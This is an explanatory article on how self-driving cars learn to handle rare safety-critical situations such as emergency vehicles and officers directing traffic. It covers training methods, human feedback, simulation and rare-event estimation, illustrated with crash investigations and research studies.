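# Human feedback and simulation in teaching self-driving cars to handle rare hazards

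## What are rare safety-critical situations, and how do driving systems learn?

Developers largely train a self-driving car's software on examples instead of writing it rule by rule, and training works best for situations that happen often. Some dangerous situations are rare, such as an ambulance coming up from behind, a school bus with its stop arm out, or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. Suppose a developer has trained a car in a simulator that contains ordinary traffic but no emergency vehicles. On a real highway, an ambulance approaches and turns on its siren. The software has no category for ambulances, so it classifies this one as a large white car, which requires no special response. The car keeps its lane and speed, and the ambulance has to find another way past.

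The scene is hypothetical. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) used the ambulance to motivate a method tested only in simple games. The white car comes from *Identifying artificial intelligence “blind spots”*, an MIT CSAIL news article about that work. The scene is still useful because nothing in the car breaks down and the software does what its training prepared it to do.

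A rare safety-critical situation is one that seldom occurs in ordinary driving and in which a wrong action can cause serious harm. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) searched 6,391,012 miles of recent driving logs from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet. Automatic search rules selected 6,888 of those miles, about 0.1%, and human reviewers then rejected roughly 70% of the selection as ordinary. That left about 2,000 miles, or 0.03% of the total. The criteria were broad, covering debris on the road, cyclists losing control and aggressive lane changes. Having to pull over for an emergency vehicle was a single criterion in one of eleven categories. The figure also depends on the search rules, since a hazard that matched none of them would not have been counted.

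Encounters are a better unit than miles for judging how well a car handles ambulances, because nearly all miles driven involve no ambulance. An encounter is one meeting between a car and the hazard.

### From sensors to steering

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical driving system as a chain of separate stages. Sensors (cameras, usually radar, and often lidar, which measures distance with laser light) record the surroundings, and the car works out its own position, often using a detailed map. Perception then finds the objects around the car, classifies them, and estimates their positions and speeds. Prediction forecasts where each object will go over the next several seconds. Planning chooses a trajectory (a path and its timing), and a control layer turns it into steering, throttle and brake commands.

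The alternative is end-to-end learning, in which one network takes in the sensor data and outputs a trajectory or the steering and acceleration directly. Developers train the whole network at once, so training adjusts every part of it to reduce errors in the final driving. Tesla's Full Self-Driving version 12, released in 2024, replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code with such a network. The term has since broadened. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many systems called end-to-end still contain recognisable structure, such as a map of occupied space, and that they count as end-to-end because training tunes that structure for the final driving.

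Waymo's approach falls between the two. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large model whose parts are trained jointly. The model also outputs explicit objects and road layout that engineers can check, and a separate onboard layer verifies each proposed trajectory. Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, defended this caution in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Speaking about competitors' designs, he argued that even the best models hallucinate and that a car on the road has no refresh button. Nebot and Berrio Perez, who view Tesla more favorably, think the older rule-based pipelines have the greater weakness, because the range of possible traffic situations has no practical limit and engineers can spend years adding rules for odd cases that human drivers handle without much thought.

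Each design produces a driving policy, the learned rule that turns what the car perceives into steering, braking and speed. The ambulance error can arise at more than one point in that policy.

The system may fail to detect the ambulance because a lorry hides it or because the car has no microphone to pick up the siren. It may detect the ambulance but classify it as a large white car, as in the opening scene, and then predict that it will continue down its lane like any other car. Or the system may classify the ambulance correctly but respond wrongly, for example by braking in the middle of the lane instead of pulling aside. Waymo gives another example in which perceiving the road correctly is not enough. A vehicle is on fire ahead and the lanes beside it are physically clear, so a system that considers only free space would drive past the flames.

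These errors need different fixes. A car that misses a siren may need another sensor. One that misidentifies an ambulance needs better examples of ambulances, and one that recognizes the ambulance but responds wrongly needs examples of the right response. In a system built as a chain of stages, an engineer can tell which error occurred from the output of the perception stage. A pure end-to-end network can fail in the same ways, but it may produce no intermediate label, so the engineer sees only that the trajectory went straight on.

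The opening scene is also an example of a blind spot in the sense used by Ramakrishnan and colleagues, not the area a mirror misses. A situation as the system perceives it, such as "highway, large white vehicle close by", is a blind spot if the action the policy chooses there is unacceptable in at least one real situation that looks the same to the system. Driving on may be fine next to a thousand delivery vans, but a single ambulance for which it is unacceptable makes the perceived situation a blind spot. More practice in the same simulator does not help, because the policy receives the same input for the van and the ambulance and has no basis for treating them differently.

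### Labels, imitation, and trial and reward

Driving systems learn in three main ways, and most developers combine them. The simplest uses labelled examples. People, or increasingly other programs, label objects in recordings as cyclists, traffic cones and so on, and training adjusts a network until its output matches those labels. Perception depends heavily on this method, and a network whose labels never included "ambulance" cannot classify anything as an ambulance.

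Imitation learning trains a network to copy human drivers. The network receives sensor data from one moment and predicts what the driver did next, and training reduces the difference between the prediction and the driver's action. Nebot and Berrio Perez credit this method with the natural feel of recent systems, which learn lane position, merging and yielding from human drivers. Rare situations provide few examples to copy, and those examples may be inconsistent because human drivers improvise in them too. Guan and colleagues add that once the car strays a little from what a good driver would do, it is in a position that good drivers seldom get into, so the recordings hold few examples of how to recover. The next error tends to be larger, and the errors compound until the car leaves its route or hits something. One early remedy was to add artificially disturbed positions to the training data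 so that the network had some recoveries to learn from.

Reinforcement learning trains a driving policy without showing it the correct action. The policy tries actions, receives rewards or penalties for what follows, and shifts towards actions that earn more. Developers do this mostly in simulation, where a crash does no harm. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a two-step method in which imitation first produces a policy that is competent at ordinary driving. Reinforcement learning then improves the policy where it is weak, using difficult cases from the fleet and invented ones such as abrupt cut-ins or odd construction layouts. Guan and colleagues find that reinforcement learning has played a smaller part in end-to-end driving than imitation, and consider it most useful as an addition to imitation.

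However, someone has to write the reward. A policy rewarded for smooth progress and penalised for collisions is not trained to pull over for a siren unless the simulator contains ambulances and the reward penalises getting in their way.

Simulators differ in whether other road users react to the system under test. The simplest kind replays a recording, so the other cars repeat what they did on the day, whatever the system does. In a closed-loop test, the system's actions change what happens next, so if the car brakes, the driver behind it brakes too. Many developers now generate such scenes with a world model, a generative model trained on driving records to produce new scenes and how they unfold. Waymo (2026) advertises one that can produce a tornado or an encounter with an elephant, which are too rare for a fleet to record in useful numbers, though an engineer still has to think of requesting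 them.

A second limit is the simulation gap, meaning any difference between simulator and road that makes behaviour learned in one fail in the other. For example, a simulator may have no ambulances, tyres that grip too well, or pedestrians who always look before they cross. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (Zeng and Dong, 2026) lists such gaps among the persistent problems of purely synthetic simulators. The usual check is field testing with real vehicles, on a closed site or on public roads.

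### What people can tell the system, and when

Human feedback on driving comes in three forms. The first is correction, in which a person watches the system drive and objects or takes over when its action is unacceptable. In the opening scene, a person at the wheel would have grabbed it and pulled over, which would have given the system a clear signal that driving on was wrong there, but not why. The second is demonstration, a record of a person driving that the developer compares with the system's own choices. Demonstrations are easier to collect than corrections but harder to interpret. A driver may pull over where the system would have gone straight on, but drivers also pull over to answer the phone, and often two different actions are both fine.

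In a preference rating, a person judges which of several possible manoeuvres is best or scores each one. Raters working for Xu and colleagues studied a 20-second scene, picked three possible trajectories from a handful that a model had generated, and scored each from 0 to 10. They deducted two points for unsafe or illegal driving or a late reaction, and one for braking needlessly or driving too slowly. Raters can compare trajectories that no car has ever driven.

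Whether anyone is in the driver's seat determines which of these a developer can get. With driver assistance, the software may steer, brake and accelerate, but a person must supervise it throughout and remains responsible. In driverless operation, the system does all the driving and the people on board are passengers. *Levels of Automation*, a one-page chart from the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), defines six levels. Levels 0 to 2 are assistance. At level 3, the system drives but a person must take over when prompted. Level 4 needs no human driver within a limited service area, and level 5 needs none anywhere. According to NHTSA, every vehicle on sale in the United States requires the driver's full attention at all times. That includes Teslas running Full Self-Driving (Supervised), even though the software can complete a whole city trip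 without the driver touching the controls. Waymo's robotaxis operate at level 4.

When a person supervises a driving system, they can correct a mistake within a second or so. Developers employ safety drivers, who sit in test cars and must take over when the system errs. Owners of assisted cars provide similar corrections for free each time they take the wheel. Nebot and Berrio Perez regard these interventions as a training signal that spares developers from labelling every frame.

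A driverless car has nobody to do this, but it can ask a person elsewhere for advice. Waymo's *Advice, Not Control* (2026) reports that about 70 of these remote agents were on duty for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, or one for every 43 cars. The agents do not steer. According to the company's account in The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), only a US-based team that handles crashes and safety incidents could move a vehicle, and only if it was stopped. Waymo and the other operators also say that their cars disregard dangerous advice. After an inquiry into seven companies, Senator Markey's office (2026) considered that claim doubtful in light of a federal investigation of an incident with a Waymo car. A car asks for help only when its software detects a difficulty, so a system that has confidently identified the ambulance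 as a large white car would not ask.

Raters and engineers review recordings afterwards, but they cannot watch everything. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes an automated "Critic" that reviews millions of road miles a week and flags poor driving, leaving the hardest cases to people. This is sensible, but if the Critic does not recognise a mistake, people may never see it through this process.

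Human feedback can still reach a developer from outside the company. Waymo lists "feedback from riders and communities" among its sources. Those communities include people whose jobs give them reason to notice a car's mistakes, such as a police force whose officer the car ignored, a fire department, or a school district. The school district in Austin, Texas, for example, complained about robotaxis passing its stopped school buses. Such people have no access to the software and no obligation to the developer. They object because the car got in their way or endangered somebody.

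Some of these objections end in a recall. According to NHTSA's *Vehicle Recalls*, a recall follows when the manufacturer or the regulator determines that a vehicle poses an unreasonable safety risk or fails a minimum standard. The manufacturer must then file a public report on the defect and fix it free of charge. In a software recall the fix is an update, which the company can usually send over the air without bringing cars to a garage. NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026) shows that Cruise, Pony.ai, Waymo and Zoox recalled driverless systems between 2022 and 2025. The reports matter to outsiders because they state what a developer believes went wrong.

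Two of Waymo's ten lessons are in tension. One is that nobody can find every unusual case on the road, so developers need simulation to encounter the rarest events first. The other is that driving with no human in the car brings up new situations that simulations "might unconsciously smooth over". Both are plausible. Developers can simulate an encounter with an ambulance ten thousand times without risk to anyone, but only if they think to include one. People on the road can object to behavior that no developer anticipated, though usually only when the car is already doing it in front of a real ambulance. Which hazards can developers rehearse in a simulator, and which must they learn about from people and roads?

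## Why do automated cars misjudge emergency vehicles and the people who direct traffic?

Automated cars have failed around flashing lights, parked fire engines and police officers for different reasons. Those reasons are often only partly known because companies publish little about what their software perceived before a crash.

### Flashing lights in a camera image

An object detector is the part of the perception software that finds objects in an image. For each object it outputs a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The developer sets a threshold, say 0.5, and the car ignores any detection that scores lower. Lowering the threshold makes the car miss fewer real objects but brake more often for objects that don't exist.

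In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) measured how emergency lights affect that score. The team, most of them at Ben-Gurion University in Israel, worked with the technology firm Fujitsu. They put flashers bought online on ordinary cars and filmed them with the cameras of seven commercial driving aids: a 2023 Tesla Model 3, a system from an unnamed manufacturer, and five dashcams with features such as lane-departure warnings. They then ran the footage through four open-source detectors (YOLO, SSD, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN). The driving aids served only as cameras, so the results do not show how Tesla's own software would have handled the footage.

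In one Tesla recording, a white Honda Civic stood with its flashers off for 15 seconds and on for another 15. The object detectors' confidence that it was a car stayed above 0.9 while the flashers were off but fluctuated while they were on, falling below 0.4 at times in YOLO, SSD and Faster R-CNN. In two frames from another Tesla recording, SSD scored the same car at 0.98 with its flashers off and 0.03 with them on.

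To check that the flashing was responsible, the team pointed a light sensor at one of the flashers. The light pulsed at about 1.3 cycles per second, and the detectors' confidence rose and fell at the same rate. The effect was worse in the dark. In the lowest-scoring frames from a test at five metres, Faster R-CNN's confidence score for a car with its flashers on was 0.95 in bright light and 0.59 in the dark. The effect also varied with the type of flasher. With blue flashers, Faster R-CNN still detected the car in about 90% of frames at a strict threshold of 0.9, but with red and blue ones, about 20% of its scores fell below 0.4.

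The team tried three trackers, which link detections in successive frames into a path, but none made up for the lost detections.

Under flashing lights, a detector may miss a vehicle entirely. If a fire engine is parked across the lane, this is more dangerous than the error in the opening scene, where the car did detect a vehicle.

The team proposes a fix called Caracetamol, named after the painkiller paracetamol. For each frame, one network removes the flare, and a copy of the detector, retrained on images with artificial flashers, processes the cleaned image. The original detector processes the unaltered frame, and a final step merges the two sets of detections so that none of the original detections are lost.

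Feldman and colleagues tested retraining combined with flare removal on YouTube footage of emergency vehicles. YOLO's average confidence rose from 0.50 to 0.71, and the share of its detections scoring above 0.5 rose from 51% to 100%. Faster R-CNN's average confidence rose from 0.63 to 0.81, but retraining alone had brought it to 0.80, so removing the flare added almost nothing. SSD gained only 0.07. Flare removal took about 5 milliseconds per frame on a desktop graphics card, which is fast enough for driving.

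These gains are real but limited. YOLO's detections with confidence above 0.8 fell from 24% to 7%. None of the team's five measures counts false alarms, so a detector that had become more likely to report cars, whether or not they were there, could also score well.

The study also does not explain any particular crash. In *Emergency Vehicle Lights Can Screw Up a Car’s Automated Driving System*, a WIRED article about an earlier round of the work that Ben-Gurion University reprinted, co-author Ben Nassi says, "I do not claim that I know why Teslas crash into emergency vehicles." Many carmakers also use radar or lidar, which do not depend on the camera image. However, NHTSA told the researchers that it knew of some driver assistance systems that had not responded appropriately to emergency lights.

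### Too few examples to learn from

Feldman and colleagues needed pictures of emergency vehicles at night with their lights on to train their remedy. They started from BDD100K, a public driving dataset from Berkeley with 100,000 images. By their count, about 27,500 of these were night scenes, but the dataset lacked the lit emergency vehicles they needed, so they added artificial red and blue flares to the night images. They expect real photographs would have worked better.

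A shortage like this can go unnoticed because of how developers score classifiers. Suppose a dataset contains 100,000 labelled vehicles, of which 50 are ambulances. A classifier that labels every one of them as an ordinary vehicle is 99.95% accurate, even though it misses every ambulance. The fault appears only if someone scores the ambulances separately, which gives 0 out of 50.

The same imbalance affects training. If every error counts equally, the ambulances contribute at most 50 of 100,000 possible errors, and the network can reduce its total errors more by getting slightly better at telling vans from lorries. A developer can make each ambulance error count for more, but with only 50 examples the network may learn the peculiarities of those 50. If most of them were white with an orange stripe, it could still mistake a yellow ambulance for a van.

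The obvious answer is to collect more examples on purpose. *Capability spotlight* (Djuric and Yang, 2022), a blog post by two perception engineers at the driverless-lorry developer Aurora, describes how the company does this. Aurora's staff drove police-issue vehicles around test tracks in Pennsylvania and Ohio, acting out traffic stops, high-speed pursuits and accident scenes. Other staff drove vehicles fitted with Aurora's sensors and demonstrated the right response, such as slowing down beside a parked police car or pulling over to let one pass. Labels can teach a network to recognise an ambulance, but these demonstrations also show how to respond to one. Aurora then turned the recordings into simulations and generated thousands of variations.

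Aurora was training its system to treat rapid changes in the brightness and colour of a vehicle's lights as a sign of an emergency vehicle. Flashing can help Aurora's system even though it disturbed the Ben-Gurion team's detectors, because those detectors examined each frame separately and flashing is only recognisable across several frames. Aurora was still "looking into" training on labelled audio to detect sirens.

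After detecting an active emergency vehicle, the system is meant to work out whether the vehicle affects its path, take any immediate action and alert a remote assistant. The engineers relied on former truck drivers for habits that aren't in any traffic code. Those drivers don't slow down, change lanes or yield until they can tell whether an emergency vehicle will affect their lane. The post describes plans from 2022 and gives no detection rates.

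Djuric and Yang also overestimate how often the problem arises. They estimate that Texas has one emergency vehicle on the road for every 70 or so lane miles, assuming that a tenth of about 10,000 vehicles are out at any time on 679,917 lane miles of highway. Those numbers give one for every 680 lane miles, and even that includes vehicles with their lights off.

### How changing labels erased a pedestrian's path

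On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. More training examples would not have fixed everything that went wrong. An officer directing traffic in the middle of a junction presents a similar problem, because the software does not expect a person on foot there either.

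The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's records. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), shows that the sensors worked but the software mishandled what they detected. Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away.

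Uber's software predicted an object's path from its label and its tracking history. The label came with a typical goal. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane would probably continue along it. The tracking history was a record of the object's earlier positions, which showed the direction it was moving. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the history. It also treated anything labelled "other" as stationary.

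| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
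| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

The woman was walking steadily across the road the whole time. Her earlier positions would have shown this, but each time the software relabelled her, it treated her as a new object with no history. When a label lasted long enough to build up some history, the software assumed that she was travelling along the road, as a vehicle or bicycle normally would. It could have predicted that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk, but only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

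At 1.5 seconds before impact, the car planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency. Uber had designed it to wait one second before braking in an emergency, because the company feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. Even after that second, the software did not brake hard, because Uber had designed it to do so only when that could prevent a crash. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alert and began planning a gradual slowdown. The car hit her at 39 mph.

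Uber relied on the safety driver to deal with such emergencies, but the software gave her no alert when the one-second delay began. She was not watching the road. Records from a video-streaming service show that her account was playing a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone before setting off. She looked down again 6 seconds before impact, looked up about 1 second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car struck the woman.

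The NTSB named the test driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and also blamed Uber's weak safety culture. The previous autumn, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Its managers seldom checked the video of the drivers. The company also switched off Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's walk, assuming its sensors worked ideally, and its braking avoided the collision in 17.

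Uber's safety drivers told investigators that they routinely met jaywalking pedestrians while the system was driving. Their training included motorised dummies that stepped into the road away from crosswalks. Uber's staff therefore knew about the hazard well before the crash, but the software's design made no allowance for it.

After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it kept an object's history when the object's label changed and could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road at any point. Uber also removed the one-second delay. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the revised software identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time.

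### Parked emergency vehicles and drivers who did not react

Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, keeps the car in its lane and at a distance from the vehicle ahead, but the driver is still supposed to watch the road. In August 2021, NHTSA began investigating crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit emergency vehicles that had stopped to deal with earlier accidents. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) lists 16 such crashes between January 2018 and January 2022, including some into road maintenance trucks, with a total of 15 injuries and one death.

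All sixteen crashes happened on controlled-access highways. In those with video, a driver could have seen the scene for an average of 8 seconds before impact. The collision warning went off in most of the crashes, and automatic braking intervened in about half. On average, Autopilot disengaged less than a second before the first impact.

The drivers seem to have satisfied the car's attention check without paying attention. Detailed records were available for eleven crashes, and in all of them the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel. No driver took evasive action between 5 and 2 seconds before impact. In nine of the eleven, Autopilot gave no reminder to pay attention until the last minute before the crash, and in four of those it gave none at all.

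Feldman and colleagues suspected that flashing lights kept the cars from stopping by themselves, and in October 2021 NHTSA asked Tesla about software updates meant to improve the detection of emergency lights in low light. But the footage and detection records from the sixteen crashes are not public. The researchers also point out that the radar's failure to detect the parked vehicles would still need an explanation.

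NHTSA's investigation ended up focusing on the drivers. *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed the investigation, reports that investigators reviewed 956 crashes of many kinds and found 467 relevant. In 211 of these, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. The agency concluded that Autopilot gave drivers confidence in it but did too little to keep them attentive. NHTSA identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse appeared to have played a part.

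Tesla filed a recall covering about two million cars in December 2023. The remedy strengthened driver warnings and tried to make it clearer when Autopilot was on. This may well have been the quickest way to prevent deaths, but better warnings do not help a car recognise a parked fire engine.

In April 2024, NHTSA opened a further inquiry into whether the recall remedy worked, because it had concerns about crashes in updated cars and the results of its own preliminary tests. One part of the remedy made Autopilot start with a single pull of a lever, but NHTSA found that this setting was off by default in cars already on the road. Drivers could also switch the setting on and off, even while driving. In March 2026, a separate investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving reached the stage that typically precedes a recall. It covered about 3.2 million vehicles, according to CNA's *US regulator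 ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*.

### An officer who disappears from view

A driverless car has to interpret a police officer's signals by itself or ask for help. It must detect the person in the road, recognise that they can overrule the traffic light, and work out what their gesture means, which lane it is meant for, and how long it applies. An officer may raise one palm to stop a line of cars while waving a second line through with the other hand.

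In November 2026, Waymo filed two software recalls, one over manual traffic control and one over closed freeway lanes. The traffic-control recall came after a collision in which a Waymo had followed an officer's directions before something briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The company had completed the software update on 6 November, about two weeks before it announced the recall.

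This short account shows that the car could follow an officer's directions, so the failure involved more than recognising a police uniform. It doesn't explain what the software did once the officer was hidden. The software may have dropped the instruction and gone back to obeying the traffic light, as though the officer had left. Or it may have kept following an instruction that the officer had since changed. The first problem would require the software to retain instructions for longer after losing sight of an officer, while the second would require it to discard them sooner. Human drivers in this situation usually slow down until they can see the officer again.

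This is also partly why scoring single images is not enough. A classifier could label every visible officer correctly and still contribute to a collision, because no officer is visible at the critical moment. To test for this, a developer would need a scene in which an officer gives a direction and a lorry then passes between the officer and the car.

### Getting out of an ambulance's way

On 1 March 2026, a Waymo obstructed an ambulance responding to a shooting in the nightlife district of Austin, Texas. The gunman killed three people and injured 15 others. According to The Texas Tribune, a video shows the car blocking the street as paramedics tried to reach the scene, and the ambulance driver had to find another route. A police officer drove the car into a nearby parking garage within about two minutes of arriving. Local emergency officials said the delay had not significantly affected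 the response.

It is unclear from the public account whether the car had recognised the ambulance. Even if it had, stopping may have been the wrong response. Stopping for a siren is sensible on a wide road, but in a narrow street the ambulance needs the space where the car has stopped.

It is hard to tell how often automated cars misjudge emergency vehicles and people directing traffic. The Texas Tribune reports that Austin had logged 230 problems with self-driving cars since 2023, including collisions, near misses, blocked traffic and ignored police directions. The city also complained that the cars illegally passed school buses. Nobody recorded how many times a car responded correctly to an officer or an ambulance, so the tally cannot give a failure rate per encounter.

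Low collision counts also don't show how well self-driving cars respond to emergency vehicles. Austin recorded two crashes involving a self-driving car in 2024, while the surrounding county had 15,872 vehicle crashes of all kinds. Even if self-driving cars are much safer overall, they may still be poor at making way for ambulances, just as the classifier with 99.95% accuracy missed all 50 ambulances. Crash statistics also leave out any car that blocks an ambulance without hitting anything.

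Better perception would meet only some of the practical needs of emergency services. Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the Austin school district's police, said the last thing he would want is an autonomous vehicle keeping responders from the injured during an incident at a school. San Antonio's police and fire departments have received guidance on what to do when a car stops responding, how to reach the company for immediate help, and how to redirect cars away from a scene. Dallas officials were still working out their procedures when the shooting happened. A road safety advocate noted that four years earlier, an Austin officer could not have got into such a car and moved it. Texas rules due to take effect at the end of May 2026 require operators to give the state a plan for how emergency responders should deal with their vehicles.

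## What can simulation teach about rare events?

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, call the scarcity of dangerous moments in ordinary driving data the curse of rarity. Their 2022 draft of the paper puts the crash rate of average American drivers at about 1.9 per million miles, or one crash every 530,000 miles. A developer whose car drives that well gets about one crash to learn from in half a million miles of recordings. If the car improves and crashes half as often, the developer has to record about a million miles to get one.

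How much a simulator helps depends on why rare events are hard to learn from in the first place.

### Noise from ordinary moments

A neural network learns in small steps. At each step, the training program takes a batch of examples, calculates how the network's parameters (its adjustable numbers) should change to improve the result for each example, and averages those changes. The average is an estimate of the gradient, the direction in which the parameters should move.

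Liu and Feng assume that, for a skill such as avoiding collisions, ordinary moments contribute nothing useful to training on average. Each one still shifts the parameters in some direction, and these shifts cancel out only over a very large number of examples, so within a single batch they add noise. The useful changes come from the few critical moments, which most batches don't contain.

Liu and Feng prove how much the noise matters. Suppose that one moment in a million is critical. If the training program ignores the pushes from all the others, the estimated gradient is still right on average, but its variance (how widely it scatters from batch to batch) is at least a million times smaller. In general, if ρ is the share of critical moments:

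variance using all moments ≥ (1/ρ) × variance using only the critical ones

Liu and Feng correctly describe the variance as growing exponentially with rarity, but this sounds worse than it is because they define rarity as the number of zeros, so one in a million has a rarity of 6. An event ten times rarer has ten times the variance, which ten times the data would offset. The proof also assumes that an ordinary moment changes the parameters about as much as a critical one, which Liu and Feng think is roughly true early in training, when the parameters are still random.

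It isn't obvious which moments count as critical. According to the 2022 draft, they should include near misses as well as crashes, because a policy trained only on crashes receives penalties but has no examples of what would have earned a reward. Much of a crash recording can be cut, since the minutes before another driver swerves show ordinary driving.

Perception has the same problem. According to Liu and Feng, common examples often outnumber safety-critical ones by more than a million to one, while the usual methods of rebalancing a dataset work only for ratios below about a thousand to one. Even the earlier example of 50 ambulances among 100,000 vehicles, a ratio of 2,000 to one, exceeds that limit.

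People learn to drive in under a hundred hours, as Liu and Feng point out, and most do so without crashing. The curse of rarity therefore comes from how networks currently learn, and a model that reasoned better from general knowledge might avoid it.

### Estimating a rare failure from 900 drives

Suppose another driver swerves into a self-driving car's lane on one drive in 50,000, and the self-driving car crashes in half of these encounters. Its crash rate is then one in 100,000 drives. A developer who doesn't know this rate needs about 100 crashes to estimate it from ordinary drives with a typical error of 10%, which takes about 10 million drives.

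In a simulator, the developer can make the swerve happen on one drive in five, so that the car crashes on one drive in ten. Raising the swerve rate by a factor of 10,000 has raised the crash rate by the same factor, so each simulated crash should count as one ten-thousandth of a crash. After 900 drives there will be about 90 crashes, which count as 0.009 of a crash. Dividing by 900 gives the correct rate, one crash in 100,000 drives.

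The typical error is again 10% of the rate. This fraction equals √((1 − c)/(nc)), where n is the number of drives and c is the share that end in a crash. The formula gives 0.1 both for ten million drives with c at 1/100,000 and for 900 drives with c at 1/10.

This method is called importance sampling, and its general formula is:

estimated rate = (1/n) × Σ f(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the traffic on the i-th simulated drive, and f(xᵢ) is 1 if that drive ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. The probability of that traffic is p(xᵢ) on real roads and q(xᵢ) in the simulator. The drive's weight is the ratio p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ). In the example, this is 1/10,000 for every drive with a swerve.

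The weights are accurate only if p is. If p is based on drivers swerving on one drive in 50,000, but real drivers swerve on one in 10,000, the true crash rate is five times the estimate, and running more simulated drives will not reveal the error.

Complex traffic causes a different problem, because the weight of a drive is the product of the ratios for everything the simulator changed. Suppose a neighbouring car has 100 chances to cut in during a drive, and takes each one with a probability of 1% in reality and 5% in the simulator. A typical simulated drive contains five cut-ins and has a weight of about 0.016. About one drive in 170 contains none and has a weight of 62. If the self-driving car crashes on one of those drives, that crash counts nearly 4,000 times as much as a crash on a typical drive, and the estimate jumps. Liu and Feng note in their draft that the scatter in such estimates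 can grow exponentially with the number of variables, which is why most tests based on importance sampling had been limited to simple scenes.

Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, partly solved this problem by changing the natural behaviour of the simulated traffic only at a few well-chosen moments. At all other moments, p equals q, so the ratio is 1 and adds no scatter. They trained the background vehicles to choose when to make a dangerous manoeuvre and which one to make. Their method greatly reduced the test miles needed, and the estimates remained right on average.

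### Dense reinforcement learning

In 2023, Feng, Liu and their colleagues at the University of Michigan went further with dense reinforcement learning. This method trains the program that controls the background vehicles to find manoeuvres that expose weaknesses in the car under test. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the program would have to learn from whole drives in which almost none of its actions matter.

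Dense reinforcement learning removes the states that are not safety-critical from each simulated drive and joins up the rest. It cuts the long stretches in which everybody behaves as expected and keeps events such as a driver running a red light, an example given by Mcity, the university's centre for automated vehicles. If the background vehicles make ten decisions a second, a ten-minute drive contains 6,000 decisions. If the danger lasts three seconds, only 30 remain, and the training program can link a crash to the decisions that led to it.

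The team tested the result on a real automated car, which drove on highway and urban test tracks while augmented reality placed simulated vehicles around it. They reported that their method made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. This speedup applies to measuring how safe a car is, not to teaching it to drive safely.

*Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) later extended dense reinforcement learning to adaptive test environments. Liu and Feng (2024) called the method a significant step but said there was still no theory to guide the use of rare-event data. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) raises another objection, that methods for finding rare events have often been used only to test cars, which leaves open how to use those events to make cars drive better.

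### Training a policy against an attacker

Adversarial training uses dangerous scenes to change the driving policy. A developer might start with a recorded scene in which a van in the next lane keeps its distance. A program, usually called the attacker, changes the van's path so that the van cuts in just ahead of the car. The policy then drives through the altered scene in a closed-loop simulation. If it brakes too late and crashes, reinforcement learning penalises the crash and adjusts the policy. The adjusted policy may now handle that cut-in, so the attacker searches for a variant it can't handle, and the cycle repeats.

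The attacker needs limits because, if its only reward is for causing crashes, it may learn to ram the car in ways no driver could avoid, and the policy learns nothing useful from those crashes.

*VILTA* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose Google model that interprets images and text, to plan the attacks. It runs in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and starts from simulated traffic instead of recordings. A rule picks the vehicle nearest to the self-driving car and assigns it one of six dangerous manoeuvres. For example, a vehicle ahead in the same lane brakes suddenly, and an oncoming one may drift across the centre line. A simple program predicts where the vehicle would normally go, and Gemini edits that path to make it more dangerous. Further steps smooth the path and make sure a real vehicle could follow it.

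Editing mattered, because in 100 sampled cases the paths Gemini wrote from scratch were more varied than the normal paths but came no closer to the car.

Chen and colleagues trained VILTA's policy in one virtual town and tested it there and in two others. They compared it with VLM-RL, which uses a vision-language model to calculate rewards, and CAT, an earlier form of adversarial training. Averaged over the three towns, VILTA's policy crashed on 34% of drives in traffic with attacks, compared with 48% for VLM-RL and 57% for CAT.

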